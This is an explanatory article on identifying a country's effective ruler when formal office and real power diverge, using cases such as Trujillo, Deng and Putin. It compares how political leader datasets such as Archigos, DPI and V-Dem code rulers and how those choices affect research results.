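# Identifying the effective ruler when formal office and real power diverge

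## What is an effective ruler?

Rafael Trujillo ruled the Dominican Republic from 1930 until his assassination on 30 May 1961, but he was not president for all of that time. Jacinto Peynado and then Manuel Troncoso de la Concha held the office between 16 August 1938 and 18 May 1942. Trujillo remained leader of the ruling party, as Baturo and Elkink (2017) note in *On the Importance of Personal Sources of Power in Politics*, and continued to run the country. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, in *Introducing Archigos*, use him as their example of a strongman who keeps power after giving up the title. Archigos is their dataset of the political leaders of 188 countries since 1875. The Center for Systemic Peace, which scores how democratic each country is, also treats the years from 1930 to 1961 as a single dictatorship.

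An effective ruler is the person who actually exercises supreme executive power, whatever post he or she holds. Trujillo was the country's effective ruler throughout. Most other words for leaders describe offices. A head of state represents the country at official and ceremonial functions, and a head of government manages its day-to-day administration. The World Factbook, under *Executive branch*, gives the examples of Britain, where the monarch holds the first office and the prime minister the second, and the United States, where the president holds both. The local name of an office can mislead. South Africa's president, for example, is what political scientists would normally call a prime minister, as Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Codebook*, the manual for a dataset of leaders since 1789.

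The nominal head is the person who formally holds the highest executive office. In most countries at most times, either the nominal head is the effective ruler or everybody knows who is. A figurehead is a nominal head for whom someone else makes the decisions on important matters, as Trujillo did for Presidents Peynado and Troncoso. The two presidents had formal authority, the legal right to decide, while Trujillo had real authority, effective control over what the government decided.

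A leader dataset is a table listing who ruled each country on each date, usually with how they entered and left power. Each row normally covers one leader spell, an unbroken period in which the dataset records the same person as ruler. Version 4.1 of Archigos, which runs to the end of 2015, has 3,409 rows in the copy that *R/data-leaders.R* documents. Each row gives the leader's name, the spell's start and end dates, and the manner of entry and exit. A separate file of case descriptions explains disputed choices and is now almost 900 pages long, according to the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page. Other tables record the holders of particular offices instead of naming one ruler per country. Lund University's *Authoritarian regime and democratic forms of government* summarises work by Jan Teorell and Staffan Lindberg that covers 3,937 heads of state and 2,874 heads of government separately.

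### Why researchers record individual rulers

Much research on war and foreign policy has explained states' actions by features of the states themselves, such as whether they are democracies or great powers or share a border. Goemans and colleagues object that these features hardly change from year to year, so they cannot account well for when a war begins or ends. Rulers do change, and they differ in how secure they are. Chiozza and Goemans (2011), in *Data and measurement*, say a major reason so few scholars had studied leaders and international conflict was the lack of systematic data on leaders.

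Since the economist Anthony Downs's work of 1957, political scientists have often assumed that leaders choose policies in order to stay in office. Testing that assumption requires knowing when each leader's rule began and ended, so tenure, the length of time a ruler lasts, was an obvious thing to record. Tenure varies widely. In the original Archigos data, the median time in office is 729 days, the mean is about 1,523 days, and the longest-lasting five per cent of leaders stay for more than 16 years.

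How rulers leave matters as well as when. Goemans and colleagues count 1,893 exits that followed the country's rules, and in 93 per cent of these the former leader suffered no punishment in the following year. Of the 567 leaders whom people inside the country removed irregularly, for instance by a coup or revolt, only 19 per cent escaped punishment, while 43 per cent went into exile, 18 per cent went to prison and 20 per cent were killed by their opponents. These figures are relevant to the theory of gambling for resurrection, which holds that a leader in danger of losing power may start or prolong a war that is a poor bet for the country. Such a gamble looks irrational if the worst that can follow is a comfortable retirement, but less so if the leader expects prison or death.

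Knowing who ruled can also change how researchers interpret a pattern in the data. Goemans and colleagues re-examined 122 international crises in which a state challenged an opponent it had challenged before. Earlier work had found that challengers were more willing to comply or compromise where a previous settlement existed. This was true when the same leader made the new challenge. Such leaders refused to comply or compromise in 72 per cent of crises without a prior settlement and in 41 per cent of those with one. Under new leaders the figures were 53 and 43 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce. There were only 47 crises under new leaders, so the absence of a clear effect is weak evidence that there is none. The comparison depends on sorting the crises by who ruled, so a coder who mistook a change of president for a change of ruler would put a crisis in the wrong group.

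Records of how leaders enter and leave power also reveal upheavals that barely change a country's democracy score. When Fidel Castro replaced Fulgencio Batista, Cuba's score on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), rose only from −9 to −7. A leader dataset shows that Batista was driven out and Castro came in by force.

The Dominican case shows how naming the wrong ruler distorts such data. Trujillo ruled for almost 31 years and was assassinated in 1961. A coder who copied the list of presidents would give him two spells, of eight and ten years, both with regular exits, because he handed over the presidency a second time in 1952, to his brother Héctor. Peynado's death in office in 1940 would count as the natural death of a ruler. Trujillo's assassination would be missing, because Joaquín Balaguer was president at the time and Archigos records what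 happens to former leaders only for the first year after they lose power. Such errors can also spread, because later datasets reuse the names. Princeton University's *Political Leaders’ Affiliation Database*, for example, covers 1,044 "effective leaders" as Archigos defines them.

### Five ways in which title and power diverge

In the simplest case, formal office and real power diverge openly and by design. A monarch or president may hold a ceremonial office while law or convention gives the work of governing to someone else. For example, the British monarch formally appoints ministers, but the prime minister chooses them. To identify the effective ruler in such cases, a coder needs to know only the constitution and how people apply it.

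Power may instead come with a post outside the ordinary offices of state, usually in a party or religious hierarchy. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union as general secretary of the Communist Party while Alexei Kosygin was premier. Iran's supreme leader is the best-known religious example. A list of presidents and prime ministers would omit such rulers, but their posts are public, and a successor can expect to gain much of the power.

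A strongman can step down and keep control, as Trujillo did. Baturo and Mikhaylov (2014), in *Reading The Tea Leaves*, cite a Haitian name for the practice, *politique de doublure*, or politics of the understudy. They describe how Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua, under pressure from the United States, installed Leonardo Argüello as president in 1947. Argüello tried to rule independently, and Somoza removed him 26 days after the inauguration. Somoza then found a more compliant replacement and took the presidency back in 1950. Such a man's power rests on a party, a fortune, the loyalty of officers, and officials who owe him their jobs, none of which he hands over with the office. Baturo and Elkink trace the idea to Rome, where *potestas* meant the powers of an office and *auctoritas* the personal standing of the individual. The emperor Augustus claimed to surpass his colleagues only in *auctoritas*,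 but he also commanded the legions in several provinces, which must have encouraged others to respect his standing.

Two leaders may share power, each able to decide some matters without the other's permission. Under the later Roman Empire's rule of two, a senior emperor governed jointly with a junior one, his designated successor, until the senior emperor died or withdrew. Leaders with equal titles can still hold unequal power. Marcus Aurelius gave his co-emperor Lucius the same formal powers as himself, but Baturo and Elkink cite historical work suggesting that the Roman public still knew which of them was senior. Sometimes a nominal subordinate is the stronger partner. A later section discusses whether Vladimir Putin and Dmitry Medvedev shared power in this way.

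Finally, a ruler may be absent or incapacitated while others act in his name. After a stroke disabled Woodrow Wilson in October 1919, his wife Edith and his doctor controlled which papers and visitors reached him. Some constitutions provide for a regent, whom Chatterton and colleagues define as someone governing for a person incapable of ruling, usually because of immaturity, insanity or a stay abroad. Regents are fairly easy to record because they have a title and a date of appointment. Wilson's case is harder because he kept his office, nobody formally replaced him, and the people around him had an interest in making him appear more active than he was.

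A country can move from one of these divergences to another. A figurehead may build up a following and become a real partner in power, and then the ruler. An ailing strongman may fall under the control of his own staff. A coder therefore has to determine who held real power on a given date, since this can differ from a year earlier even if every office still has the same holder.

### Ruling and influencing

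All rulers listen to somebody, and some of those people are very powerful. Jacques Foccart advised Charles de Gaulle on African affairs from 1960, oversaw France's external intelligence and had helped to found the president's private security organisation. Baturo and Elkink report that he had more influence over foreign policy than the foreign minister, and that he was arguably the second most powerful man in French politics. They also report that Dick Cheney, as George W. Bush's vice president, and Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, had far more influence than others in the same posts. Yet nobody lists Foccart or Cheney as his country's ruler.

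An effective ruler differs from an influential person partly in scope. A lobbyist who secures a tax exemption has changed one decision, perhaps an important one, but has no say over the army or the choice of ministers. Scope is not enough to separate the two, however, because a trusted spouse or chief of staff may have a view on everything. The more important difference is who prevails in a disagreement with the officeholder. An effective ruler does not need the officeholder's consent, while an adviser does. De Gaulle, for example, could have refused Foccart's advice or dismissed him, and Foccart's position depended on his closeness to the president.

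Argüello's 26 days in office are informative because he disagreed with Somoza and lost. In Mexico, the president won a similar contest. Plutarco Elías Calles, the head of the ruling party, had dominated three successive presidents from 1928, at times while serving under them as a minister. Lázaro Cárdenas, who became president in 1934, replaced Calles's supporters with his own, and Calles lost his influence. One can say that Calles ruled until about then. His defeat does not show that he had only ever been an adviser, since real authority can be fragile.

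Leader datasets separate rulers from people who influence them. Chatterton and colleagues reserve one code for people who are neither head of state nor de facto leader, such as chief advisers and chiefs of staff, and ask coders to record little more about them than name, title, sex, and years of birth and death. The distinction is harder to apply to Edith Wilson, who had no official post. If she only chose what her husband saw and he then made the decisions, she was influencing him, but if he was too ill to decide and she settled matters for him, she was doing part of the ruling for some weeks or months.

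### A matter of degree and a single name

No natural threshold separates great influence from rule. After the Polish election of 2015, Jarosław Kaczyński, leader of the winning party, remained an ordinary member of parliament while two of his loyalists served as president and prime minister. Baturo and Elkink first describe him as arguably at least as influential as the two nominal leaders, then say later in the same paragraph that de facto power "clearly remained" with him. The facts they cite would support either description. Poland's partners in the European Union knew that final decisions needed his approval, so he had at least a veto. A veto over important decisions is a large share of power, but a person can hold one without giving the orders.

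Some scholars treat influence as a quantity. Baturo and Elkink estimate how much of a politician's influence comes from the office and how much from the person. The two are hard to separate because strong politicians tend to get strong posts, and the method works only where enough people move between offices over time. Even then, the estimate describes the regime as a whole rather than each individual.

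A leader dataset has less room for degrees of power, because a researcher calculating how long a ruler lasted, or whether opponents overthrew him, needs one person with a first day and a last day. Goemans and colleagues criticize earlier datasets for sometimes listing two or more leaders of a country at once. They are plainly right where the double entry was a mistake, but where two people did share power, it was the more accurate description. Listing only one of them omits the other's share of power and makes different cases look the same. A dictator with an obedient president gets the same kind of entry as a leader who is only slightly more powerful than his partner.

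Chatterton and colleagues preserve more of this information. Their coders record whether a person is head of state and whether he or she is the de facto leader. They can also mark several people as joint de facto leaders and flag a judgement as highly uncertain. This makes the data more accurate but harder to use for the research that leader datasets are meant to support. If one of two joint leaders loses power, researchers can't easily tell from the data whether the country has lost its ruler.

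## What rules do leader datasets use to name the ruler?

Archigos lists one ruler per country at a time, so its compilers, Goemans and colleagues, have to choose a name even when it is unclear who holds power. Their definition of an effective leader does not mention any office, and applying it from scratch to every country since 1875 would take a great deal of historical research. They therefore rely mostly on a default rule that infers the ruler from the type of regime. When the evidence shows that somebody else ruled, they override the default by making a coder's exception.

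### How Archigos arrives at a name

The coder starts from a list of independent states, which Archigos takes from earlier work by Gleditsch and Michael Ward, and classifies each state's regime. The default ruler is the prime minister in parliamentary regimes and the president in presidential ones. Mixed regimes have both a president with real powers and a prime minister who answers to parliament. Goemans and colleagues put Finland, France and Portugal in this group and choose the president, because presidents there typically control foreign policy. In communist states they generally choose the chairman of the party.

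Coders then need the officeholder's name and dates. The main sources are reference books by Lentz, the news digest Keesing's, two websites that list the world's rulers and officeholders, and historical newspapers for leaders before 1900. Lists of officeholders are enough for the default rule, but they rarely reveal a ruler like Trujillo. To identify such a ruler, coders need other primary and secondary sources and their own knowledge of the country.

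They give their reasons for disputed choices in the case descriptions, which had grown to about 500 pages by the time they introduced the dataset in 2009 and have nearly doubled in length since. A reader who doubts an entry can check the reasoning and references and, if unpersuaded, change the name. The data stop in 2015, so anyone identifying more recent rulers has to use another dataset or apply the rules themselves.

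The published rule covers only these four kinds of regime. It has no default for a military junta, an absolute monarchy or a state run by clergy, so for those the coder has to return to the definition and decide who exercised power. The coder also needs judgement to classify the regime. Britain and Jordan, for example, each have a monarch and a prime minister. To call Britain parliamentary and Jordan something else, the coder has to know that the British monarch leaves government to the prime minister and the king of Jordan does not. Classifying the regime therefore already involves deciding who holds real authority, although once for the whole regime instead of separately for each leader.

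Finally, the coder records how the ruler gained and lost power, and here Goemans and colleagues consider only who visibly acted. They do not count a ruler as imposed by a foreign government if that government only supported him. They code the coups against Salvador Allende in Chile and Mohammad Mosaddegh in Iran as irregular removals by domestic forces, even if another state is known to have organised them. They also decline to judge the "real" intention behind assassinations. When they name the ruler, however, they do look behind the person who visibly holds office. This combination is reasonable because a wrong name does more damage than a wrong exit code, spoiling the whole row instead of one cell. But the coder must therefore make the hardest judgement in the dataset first, and everything else depends on it.

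### Overlaps and gaps

Goemans and colleagues criticise the earlier lists by Blondel, by Bienen and van de Walle, and by Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson for double entries. These lists also had significant gaps in which they recorded nobody in power. With either fault, one leader's exit doesn't line up with the next one's entry, and a war that began during a gap can't be matched to a leader.

When a dataset names one ruler for each date, every ruler's exit is followed by another's entry, and every war can be matched to a leader. But when two people share power and one of them leaves, the data show either a complete change of ruler or no change, depending on which of the two the coder had recorded as ruler.

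### Offices, persons and shared power

Other compilers have made different choices, partly because they want the data for different purposes. *DPI2023 Database of Political Institutions* (Cruz, Keefer and colleagues, 2025) nearly reverses the Archigos approach. It counts the executive who formally holds power and occasionally makes an exception based on real power. The dataset, which the Inter-American Development Bank distributes, describes governments, parties and elections from 1975 to 2023.

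If a country has both a president and a prime minister, Cruz and colleagues classify the system by the president's powers. The system is presidential if the president can veto laws and parliament needs a supermajority to override the veto. It is also presidential if the president can appoint and dismiss the prime minister or other ministers and can also dissolve parliament. If these powers are unclear, the coders check which of the two leaders their reference books mention more often. Counting mentions is easy to repeat, but it measures prominence, so a ruler who prefers to stay in the background would score poorly.

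The two datasets differ even on France, where power is exercised openly. Archigos lists the president as the ruler, while Cruz and colleagues give France as an example of a country whose prime minister can count as chief executive even though the president has some powers. Both choices are defensible. Archigos mainly serves researchers who study war and foreign policy, and someone studying taxes or public spending may have good reason to prefer the prime minister.

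Herre (2021), in *Identifying Ideologues*, avoids choosing between formal office and real power by keeping two lists. His dataset records the economic ideology of heads of government in 178 countries from 1945 to 2019, and of leaders, defined as the most politically powerful individuals, in 182 countries from 1945 to 2015. He takes the leaders from Archigos. The two lists differ in 26 per cent of country-years. In those cases, the head of government tends to be responsible for domestic policy, while the leader is a head of state who often concentrates on foreign policy.

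*Democracy and dictatorship revisited* (Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, 2010) mainly classifies regimes, but it likewise separates the nominal head from the effective head. According to the Quality of Government Institute's summary, *Classification of Political Regimes*, the categories are parliamentary, mixed and presidential democracies and military, civilian and royal dictatorships, and the data were last updated in 2010. The two heads have separate columns, so a figurehead can appear next to the person who makes the decisions. But only one person can be listed as the effective head, so two people who share power cause the same difficulty as in Archigos.

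The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) describes the head of state and the head of government separately instead of looking for one ruler. It covers, among other things, whether each appoints the cabinet and dismisses ministers in practice. Much of its information comes from surveys that ask experts to score things nobody can observe directly. V-Dem also publishes a measure of the head of state's relative power, which compares the two offices by their power over ministers. A president who chooses and dismisses ministers himself scores higher than one who approves whatever the prime minister proposes.

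This weighting can show degrees of power, which a single name cannot, but it divides power only between two offices. A retired general who holds neither office gets no weight, however many ministers he chooses, and an expert who knows only who signed the appointments may attribute the general's power to the president. Other V-Dem data could help. Teorell and Lindberg's *Beyond Democracy-Dictatorship Measures* (2019) uses the project's data to measure how far executives depend for their appointment and dismissal on heredity, the military, a ruling party, direct election or the confidence of parliament. If a president depends heavily on the military, a coder has a reason to look for a general behind him, but would need other evidence to name one.

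*Political Leaders through Time*, a dataset by Chatterton and colleagues, goes furthest in allowing for shared power, but it also has rules for finding the strongest leader. If influence differs between policy areas, the coder goes by influence over foreign policy. If it differs between parts of the country, the de facto leader is the person with most influence in areas that hold about half the population or more. If nobody meets that test, as can happen in a civil war with two governments, the coder chooses whoever has most influence in the capital.

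The same manual, however, tells coders to consider each office as it is usually employed, "not the particular strengths/weaknesses of particular leaders". This saves work and makes the coding more consistent, because a coder judges each office only once, but it fits poorly with the aim of recording de facto leadership. A prime minister who dominates his president would still be coded as the weaker of the two if that country's prime ministers usually are. Chatterton and colleagues define a leader as someone who occupies a position at or near the apex of political power, and it is unclear whether Trujillo would qualify in the years between his presidencies.

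Two further datasets take most of their leaders from Archigos. REIGN, published by One Earth Future as the *REIGN Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance dataset*, has one row per leader per month. One Earth Future counted more than 130,000 rows by April 2019, and collection stopped in 2021. The dataset's citation page credits Goemans and his co-authors for the leader data. *The Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance Dataset (Regime data)* (Bell 2016) adds a regime type called the indirect military junta, in which the armed forces rule behind a civilian puppet. Its examples are Zaire before Mobutu and Suriname under Dési Bouterse from 1980 to 1988. This regime type records that the officeholder was a figurehead even when nobody can tell which officer was in charge.

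WhoGov, a dataset of cabinet members since 1966, marks one person a year as the de facto leader. It follows Archigos except in ten listed cases. Two of these exceptions are Portugal after 1976 and Finland after 2000. Both are among the three mixed regimes where Archigos names the president by default. These two exceptions seem to reflect a disagreement about the default rule rather than about events in either country.

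| Dataset | What it names | Room for shared power | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archigos | One person, usually found through an office | None | 1875 to 2015 |
| Cheibub and colleagues | A nominal head and an effective head | Only as a split between the two | Last updated in 2010 |
| WhoGov | One person, mostly as in Archigos | None | One month a year, usually July, from 1966 |
| REIGN | One person, building on Archigos, and a regime type | Through the regime type | 1950 to 2021 |
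| *Political Leaders through Time* | Leaders, each marked as de facto leader or not | Several de facto leaders | From 1789; codebook of 2025 |
| Database of Political Institutions | An office, with exceptions for persons | Very little | 1975 to 2023 |
| Herre | A head of government and a leader | Only as a split between the two | 1945 to 2019; leaders to 2015 |
| V-Dem | Two offices | A weight for one office against the other | From 1789; version 16 of 2026 |

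Some differences between datasets come only from the date on which they record the ruler. Archigos gives exact dates of rule, while Herre records whoever was in office on 31 December and Cruz and colleagues describe each country as of 1 January. Medvedev succeeded Putin as president of Russia on 7 May 2008, so a list of presidents has Putin for that year under the 1 January rule and Medvedev under the 31 December rule. Cruz and colleagues also count a president-elect, which makes 1993 Bill Clinton's first year although George H. W. Bush was still in office on 1 January. Yearly data can miss very short reigns. In the original Archigos data, the 5 per cent of leaders with the shortest reigns were in power for less than three weeks.

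### The default rule in China, Russia and Iran

Taken literally, the Archigos default identifies no ruler for China in 1985. The default for communist states is the party chairman, but China had abolished that post in 1982. The obvious substitute is the general secretary, who was Hu Yaobang. However, Wilson (2024) describes Hu as advancing reform under Deng Xiaoping, the paramount leader of the time. Deng was not general secretary, so Archigos can list him only as an exception.

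For communist countries, Cruz and colleagues also have a rule to list the general secretary, regardless of who is president or premier. This too gives Hu. Yet their appendix on ambiguous cases lists Zhao Ziyang for 1981 to 1989, although he was premier until 1987 and became general secretary only afterwards. They explain that for China they list the official their sources describe as most powerful. But they consider only the party chairman, general secretary, president and premier, so they never list Deng, who held none of these offices. For 1985, the rule for communist countries gives Hu, the appendix gives Zhao, and a coder who asked who stood above them both would choose Deng.

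In Russia in 2010, Medvedev was president and Putin was prime minister. Under the Archigos default, the ruler is Medvedev whether the coder classifies Russia as presidential or mixed. A coder who treated mixed systems like parliamentary ones, as Bell usually does for democracies, would name Putin. The choice of ruler therefore depends on a classification that coders make for reasons unrelated to either man. If Putin was the ruler, the parliamentary default would be right by luck, and it would have been wrong in 2007, when he was president. No office identifies the ruler in a personalist system, which concentrates power in a dictator whom neither army nor party can do much to restrain, and Bell himself gives Russia as an example of such a system.

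In 2010, Iran had an elected president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and no prime minister. If the coder classes the system as presidential, the rule names Ahmadinejad and omits the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This error is easier to fix than the Chinese one. The supreme leader holds a public post above the president, so a dataset could add a default for states run by clergy that names the holder of the highest religious office. Coders could apply this default as consistently as the old ones, and it would work for Khamenei's successor too, at least while the post kept its power. No similar default would work for Deng, because an office that identified him in 1985 would not reliably identify China's ruler in other decades. The same is true of Putin, for whom the rule would have to switch from president to prime minister in 2008 and back in 2012.

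So at least some exceptions exist only because the rules lack a suitable default, and compilers can reduce their number by writing better rules for regimes where the holder of a known post has the real power. The remaining exceptions concern people who carried their power from one office to another, or had it without a matching office. In those cases, a coder has to weigh evidence about the person.

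### Repeatability and judgement

A default rule is useful because two coders working independently should name the same ruler. But its errors do not cancel out over many countries, and more data of the same kind would not correct them, because they occur where a strongman governs through someone else. This arrangement is probably more common in dictatorships, where rulers are also more often removed by force. A dataset built on defaults alone would therefore record too many orderly handovers in dictatorships and miss some coups and assassinations, as the Dominican list of presidents does.

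Exceptions can correct these errors, but coders may not apply them evenly. Two entries in the appendix by Cruz and colleagues show this most clearly. From 1993 they list Slobodan Milošević as chief executive of Yugoslavia, although he held no federal executive office. He was then president of Serbia, one of Yugoslavia's republics, and a leading member of the Socialist Party. They make the exception because he was the undisputed de facto ruler and his formal position differed so markedly from his real one. But they leave out Deng solely because he lacked a top office. Milošević's presidency of Serbia might justify the difference, but the manual does not give that reason, and a new coder could not infer from these two decisions how to code a third case.

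Other exceptions depend heavily on what coders treat as decisive. Each is understandable, but none follows from the general rule. Haiti's president Jean-Bertrand Aristide lost power in a coup in September 1991. The National Assembly recognised his claim to the office in June 1993, and he performed presidential functions from exile. Cruz and colleagues nevertheless leave him out until he returned in October 1994, because they require an executive to be physically in the country. In Cambodia after September 1993, they record the rival chief executives Prince Ranariddh and Hun Sen as if one independent politician were in power. For Switzerland, where a council of seven governs jointly, they leave the party columns blank.

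A long case file like that of Archigos lets readers examine the evidence for an exception and reject the exception if unconvinced. It does not show whether another coder with the same evidence would have made the same exception, or whether the compilers looked equally hard everywhere. Hidden rulers are more likely to go unnoticed in countries with few historians and foreign correspondents, so the exceptions probably cluster in well-studied countries.

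The usual check on judgement is to have two people code the same cases separately and publish how often they agree. None of these datasets seems to have a published agreement rate for naming rulers. Neither Goemans and colleagues, in their account of building Archigos, nor Chatterton and colleagues, in their manual, give one. Chatterton and colleagues' coders can mark a judgement as highly uncertain, and a count of those marks would at least show how often coders doubted their own judgements.

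Some published figures on coder agreement do not measure agreement about who ruled. Herre had at least two coders evaluate whether each chief executive was left-wing, centrist or right-wing, and finds that his codings differ from those of an earlier dataset by Brambor and colleagues in only about 4 per cent of cases. The comparison includes only cases where both datasets name the same head of government, so it leaves out any disagreement about who governed. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) offers the individual experts' answers on 273 indicators, with reliability scores for the coders. These scores are useful for judging the project's measures of institutions, but they do not show whether two experts would name the same person as ruler.

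Even a real agreement rate could mislead if it covered every country and year. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 country-years are obvious and 50 are disputed. Two coders who agree on all the obvious cases and half of the disputed ones would agree in 975 cases, or 97.5 per cent. Their coding would look excellent, even though they agreed on the disputed cases no more often than if each had tossed a coin between two candidates. A useful test would report agreement on the disputed cases separately and use coders who did not know which name Archigos had chosen.

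Comparing datasets takes less work but is a weaker check, because REIGN, WhoGov and Herre's list of leaders all draw on Archigos and will repeat its mistakes. ESID's *Political settlements (PolSett) dataset codebook*, from a research centre on states and development, offers a more promising comparison. It lists one column for the compilers' own choice of de facto leader and another for the name in Archigos, so anyone could count how often the two differ. But the compilers recorded the Archigos name themselves and may have known it when they made their own choice. If so, the count would understate how much independent coders disagree.

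## How often do title and power come apart, and does it matter?

Between 1946 and 2008, someone other than the nominal head of government held effective power in nine per cent of country-years. Baturo and Elkink, in *Office or Officeholder?*, count 117 such rulers, under whom almost 200 people served as nominal heads. These figures rest on the judgements of Cheibub and colleagues, whose data name a nominal and an effective head of government for each country.

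Baturo and Mikhaylov use the same data but put such rulers at seven per cent of all leaders. The two percentages are compatible because the other is a share of country-years, so someone who rules from behind a figurehead for twenty years counts twenty times in it but only once among leaders. If seven per cent of leaders account for nine per cent of country-years, their time ruling without the title was on average roughly 30 per cent longer than the average leader's total time in power. Neither manuscript gives the totals behind its percentages, and rounding alone would allow anything from about 13 to 46 per cent.

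Baturo and Elkink also estimate that at least one in fourteen nominal leaders has little influence over policy. This is again about seven per cent, but of officeholders rather than rulers. Trujillo's case shows how much the count depends on the unit. In data that begin in 1946, he counts as one ruler, about nine country-years (1952 to 1961), or two nominal heads, his brother Héctor and Balaguer. His two earlier proxies are not counted because they held office before 1946.

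### Party secretaries and patrons

Baturo and Elkink sort the 117 rulers by the post from which they ruled. A ruler with several successive figureheads forms a pair with each, so there are more pairs than rulers.

| Position of the effective ruler | Rulers | Pairs of ruler and nominal head |
|---|---|---|
| General secretary of the ruling party | 57 | 103 |
| "National leader", typically without formal office | 23 | 40 |
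| Military ruler | 22 | 31 |
| Prime minister | 8 | 11 |
| Other, such as a regent or religious leader | 7 | 11 |

Nearly half of the rulers were party general secretaries, and in 91 of their 103 pairs the nominal head was a prime minister or premier. These arrangements were usually not secret, and a coder can find most of these rulers with a simple default rule.

The other sixty rulers held neither the top national post nor the top post in their party. This figure is the total minus the general secretaries, not a count of hidden patrons. It includes eight prime ministers, most of whose nominal superiors were kings, and heads of the armed forces, who hold a public post even if the constitution gives them no right to govern.

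The 23 "national leaders" most resemble Trujillo. Even they often had exalted titles, such as Leader of the Revolution, so many of them were not trying to hide their power. Baturo and Elkink do not give the number of country-years for each group. If the national leaders ruled for about as long as the others, they would account for a little under two per cent of all country-years.

The count also depends on which office the coder treats as the nominal one. The original data use the head of government, which gives eight pairs for China. Baturo and Elkink note that using the head of state would give ten. In the Soviet Union, the party leader was also head of state from 1977 to 1985 and again in 1988–89, so title and power coincided in those years only if the nominal office is head of state.

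Herre's figure is much higher. His heads of government differ from the leaders in Archigos in 26 per cent of country-years, but this includes countries where a president and a prime minister openly divide the work, as in France. Estimates can therefore range from under 2 per cent to 26 per cent, depending largely on whether one counts every division of executive power or only rule by someone without a formal office.

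### Figureheads who became rulers

Most figureheads never gain real power, but Baturo and Mikhaylov find twenty nominal leaders who later became effective rulers. That is about one in ten, if each of the 196 pairs involves a different nominal head. They give the example of Joaquín Balaguer, whom they describe as a figurehead president of the Dominican Republic from 1960 to 1962. He ruled the country as president from 1966 to 1978 and from 1986 to 1996.

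Joaquín Balaguer's first presidency is hard to code. Trujillo died in May 1961, so Balaguer cannot have been his figurehead for the rest of that term. Either Balaguer had begun to rule or somebody else had taken Trujillo's place. If Balaguer was ruling, he has three spells as ruler and his election in 1966 was a comeback. Otherwise, he has two spells and first took power in 1966. Researchers studying how often deposed leaders return would count him differently in each case.

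The twenty figureheads who rose to power include both those who pushed a living patron aside and some, like Balaguer, who rose only after the patron was gone. The one-in-ten rate therefore does not measure the risk that a figurehead will turn on his patron. It does show that coders cannot treat a person as a figurehead permanently, even if that description was accurate at first.

### One dictatorship as six spells

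Coding the Dominican Republic from 1930 to May 1961 by effective power gives one leader spell of about 31 years that ends with an assassination, while coding it by the presidency gives six spells.

| President | Years in office | Length up to May 1961 | Recorded end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Trujillo | 1930–1938 | 8 years | Regular handover |
| Jacinto Peynado | 1938–1940 | 2 years | Natural death |
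| Manuel Troncoso | 1940–1942 | 2 years | Regular handover |
| Rafael Trujillo | 1942–1952 | 10 years | Regular handover |
| Héctor Trujillo | 1952–1960 | 8 years | Regular handover |
| Joaquín Balaguer | 1960–1962 | 1 year | Still in office |

Counting rulers by title instead of real power splits Trujillo's 31-year rule into six spells averaging about 5.2 years. The number of exits rises from one to five, but none of the five was a real change of ruler, and Trujillo's assassination is not one of them.

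A spell of 31 years would be among the longest in Archigos, while the six presidential spells average not far above the dataset's mean of about 4.2 years. A researcher who used the presidential spells to study why some dictators last for decades would therefore have several leaders who look fairly ordinary in place of one of the best examples.

The same error can make a leader seem to take power when he already had it. In 1997 Slobodan Milošević was nearing the end of his final term as president of Serbia, so he took the presidency of Yugoslavia. Baturo and Mikhaylov write that power moved with him to the federal office, while loyal lieutenants took over the Serbian one. A list of Yugoslav presidents shows a new leader that year, but a coder who judged that Milošević already controlled the federal government from his Serbian post would record no change.

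Across all 117 rulers, coding by office instead of by effective ruler shortens the average spell by roughly 40 per cent, because it divides the same years among 196 nominal heads. This estimate counts each pair of ruler and nominal head as one spell. It is probably too low, because some rulers, like Trujillo, also held the office themselves for part of the time, and each return to it adds another spell.

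The effect on a worldwide average would be much smaller. If 117 rulers are seven per cent of all leaders, there were about 1,670 leaders, and another 79 spells would lower their average tenure by less than five per cent. But the extra spells are mostly in communist states, military regimes and personal dictatorships, so in a study comparing dictators with elected leaders, the error would mostly affect the dictators, making their tenures seem shorter than they were.

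### Does a different list change the findings?

The most direct test is to repeat a published analysis with a different list of rulers, but such tests seem to be rare. Herre (2026) reports one in *Where ideology matters*, a study of whether left-wing governments intervene more in markets than right-wing ones. He compares each country's policies before and after a change in the ideology of its head of government. Left-wing governments owned more of the economy, deregulated less and gave property rights less protection, but the effects were small, at about 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. He found no reliable difference in taxation.

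Herre then replaced the head of government's ideology with the leader's, using the leaders listed in Archigos and REIGN, and found similar results. Changing lists also changes the sample slightly. The supplement to his dataset shows that Montenegro, São Tomé and Príncipe, the Seychelles and Vanuatu have listed heads of government but no listed leaders, while the Bahamas, Belize, Brunei and Tibet have listed leaders but no listed heads of government.

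The rerun changed the ideology code for fairly few observations. The head of government and the leader are different people in 26 per cent of country-years, and Herre finds in his 2021 draft that their ideologies differ in only 19 per cent of those cases. Changing lists would therefore alter the code in about five per cent of all country-years. This could still have affected the results, because the estimates depend on changes of ideology within a country, and there were only 468 switches between left and right, in 121 countries.

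However, the test is less informative about hidden rulers. A patron is likely to choose a figurehead from his own party or family, and a communist general secretary and his premier are nearly always both coded as left-wing, so naming the wrong person usually leaves the ideology code unchanged. The code is more likely to change when rivals share power, as when a French president serves with a prime minister from the opposing party.

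Herre's reasons for using heads of government also fit some dictatorships poorly. He argues that heads of government in autocracies generally have few checks on their power, but this is not true of a premier who answers to a general secretary. The ideology code will usually still be right in such cases.

Studies of tenure and war are especially vulnerable to errors in identifying the ruler, because their results depend directly on who is coded as the leader. Only 47 of the repeated crises that Goemans and colleagues compared took place under new leaders, so mistaking a figurehead for a new ruler in five of them would misclassify more than a tenth of the group.

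### Two names for the same country and year

The political settlements dataset allows a more direct comparison of names. Schulz and Kelsall (2020), in *The Political Settlements (PolSett) Dataset Codebook*, describe a survey of 135 experts on how power was distributed in 44 countries of the Global South, covering 2,718 country-years. The dataset lists leaders' names from Archigos in one column and de facto leaders in another. The two columns differ where the experts suggested a correction, but Schulz and Kelsall do not report how often that happened.

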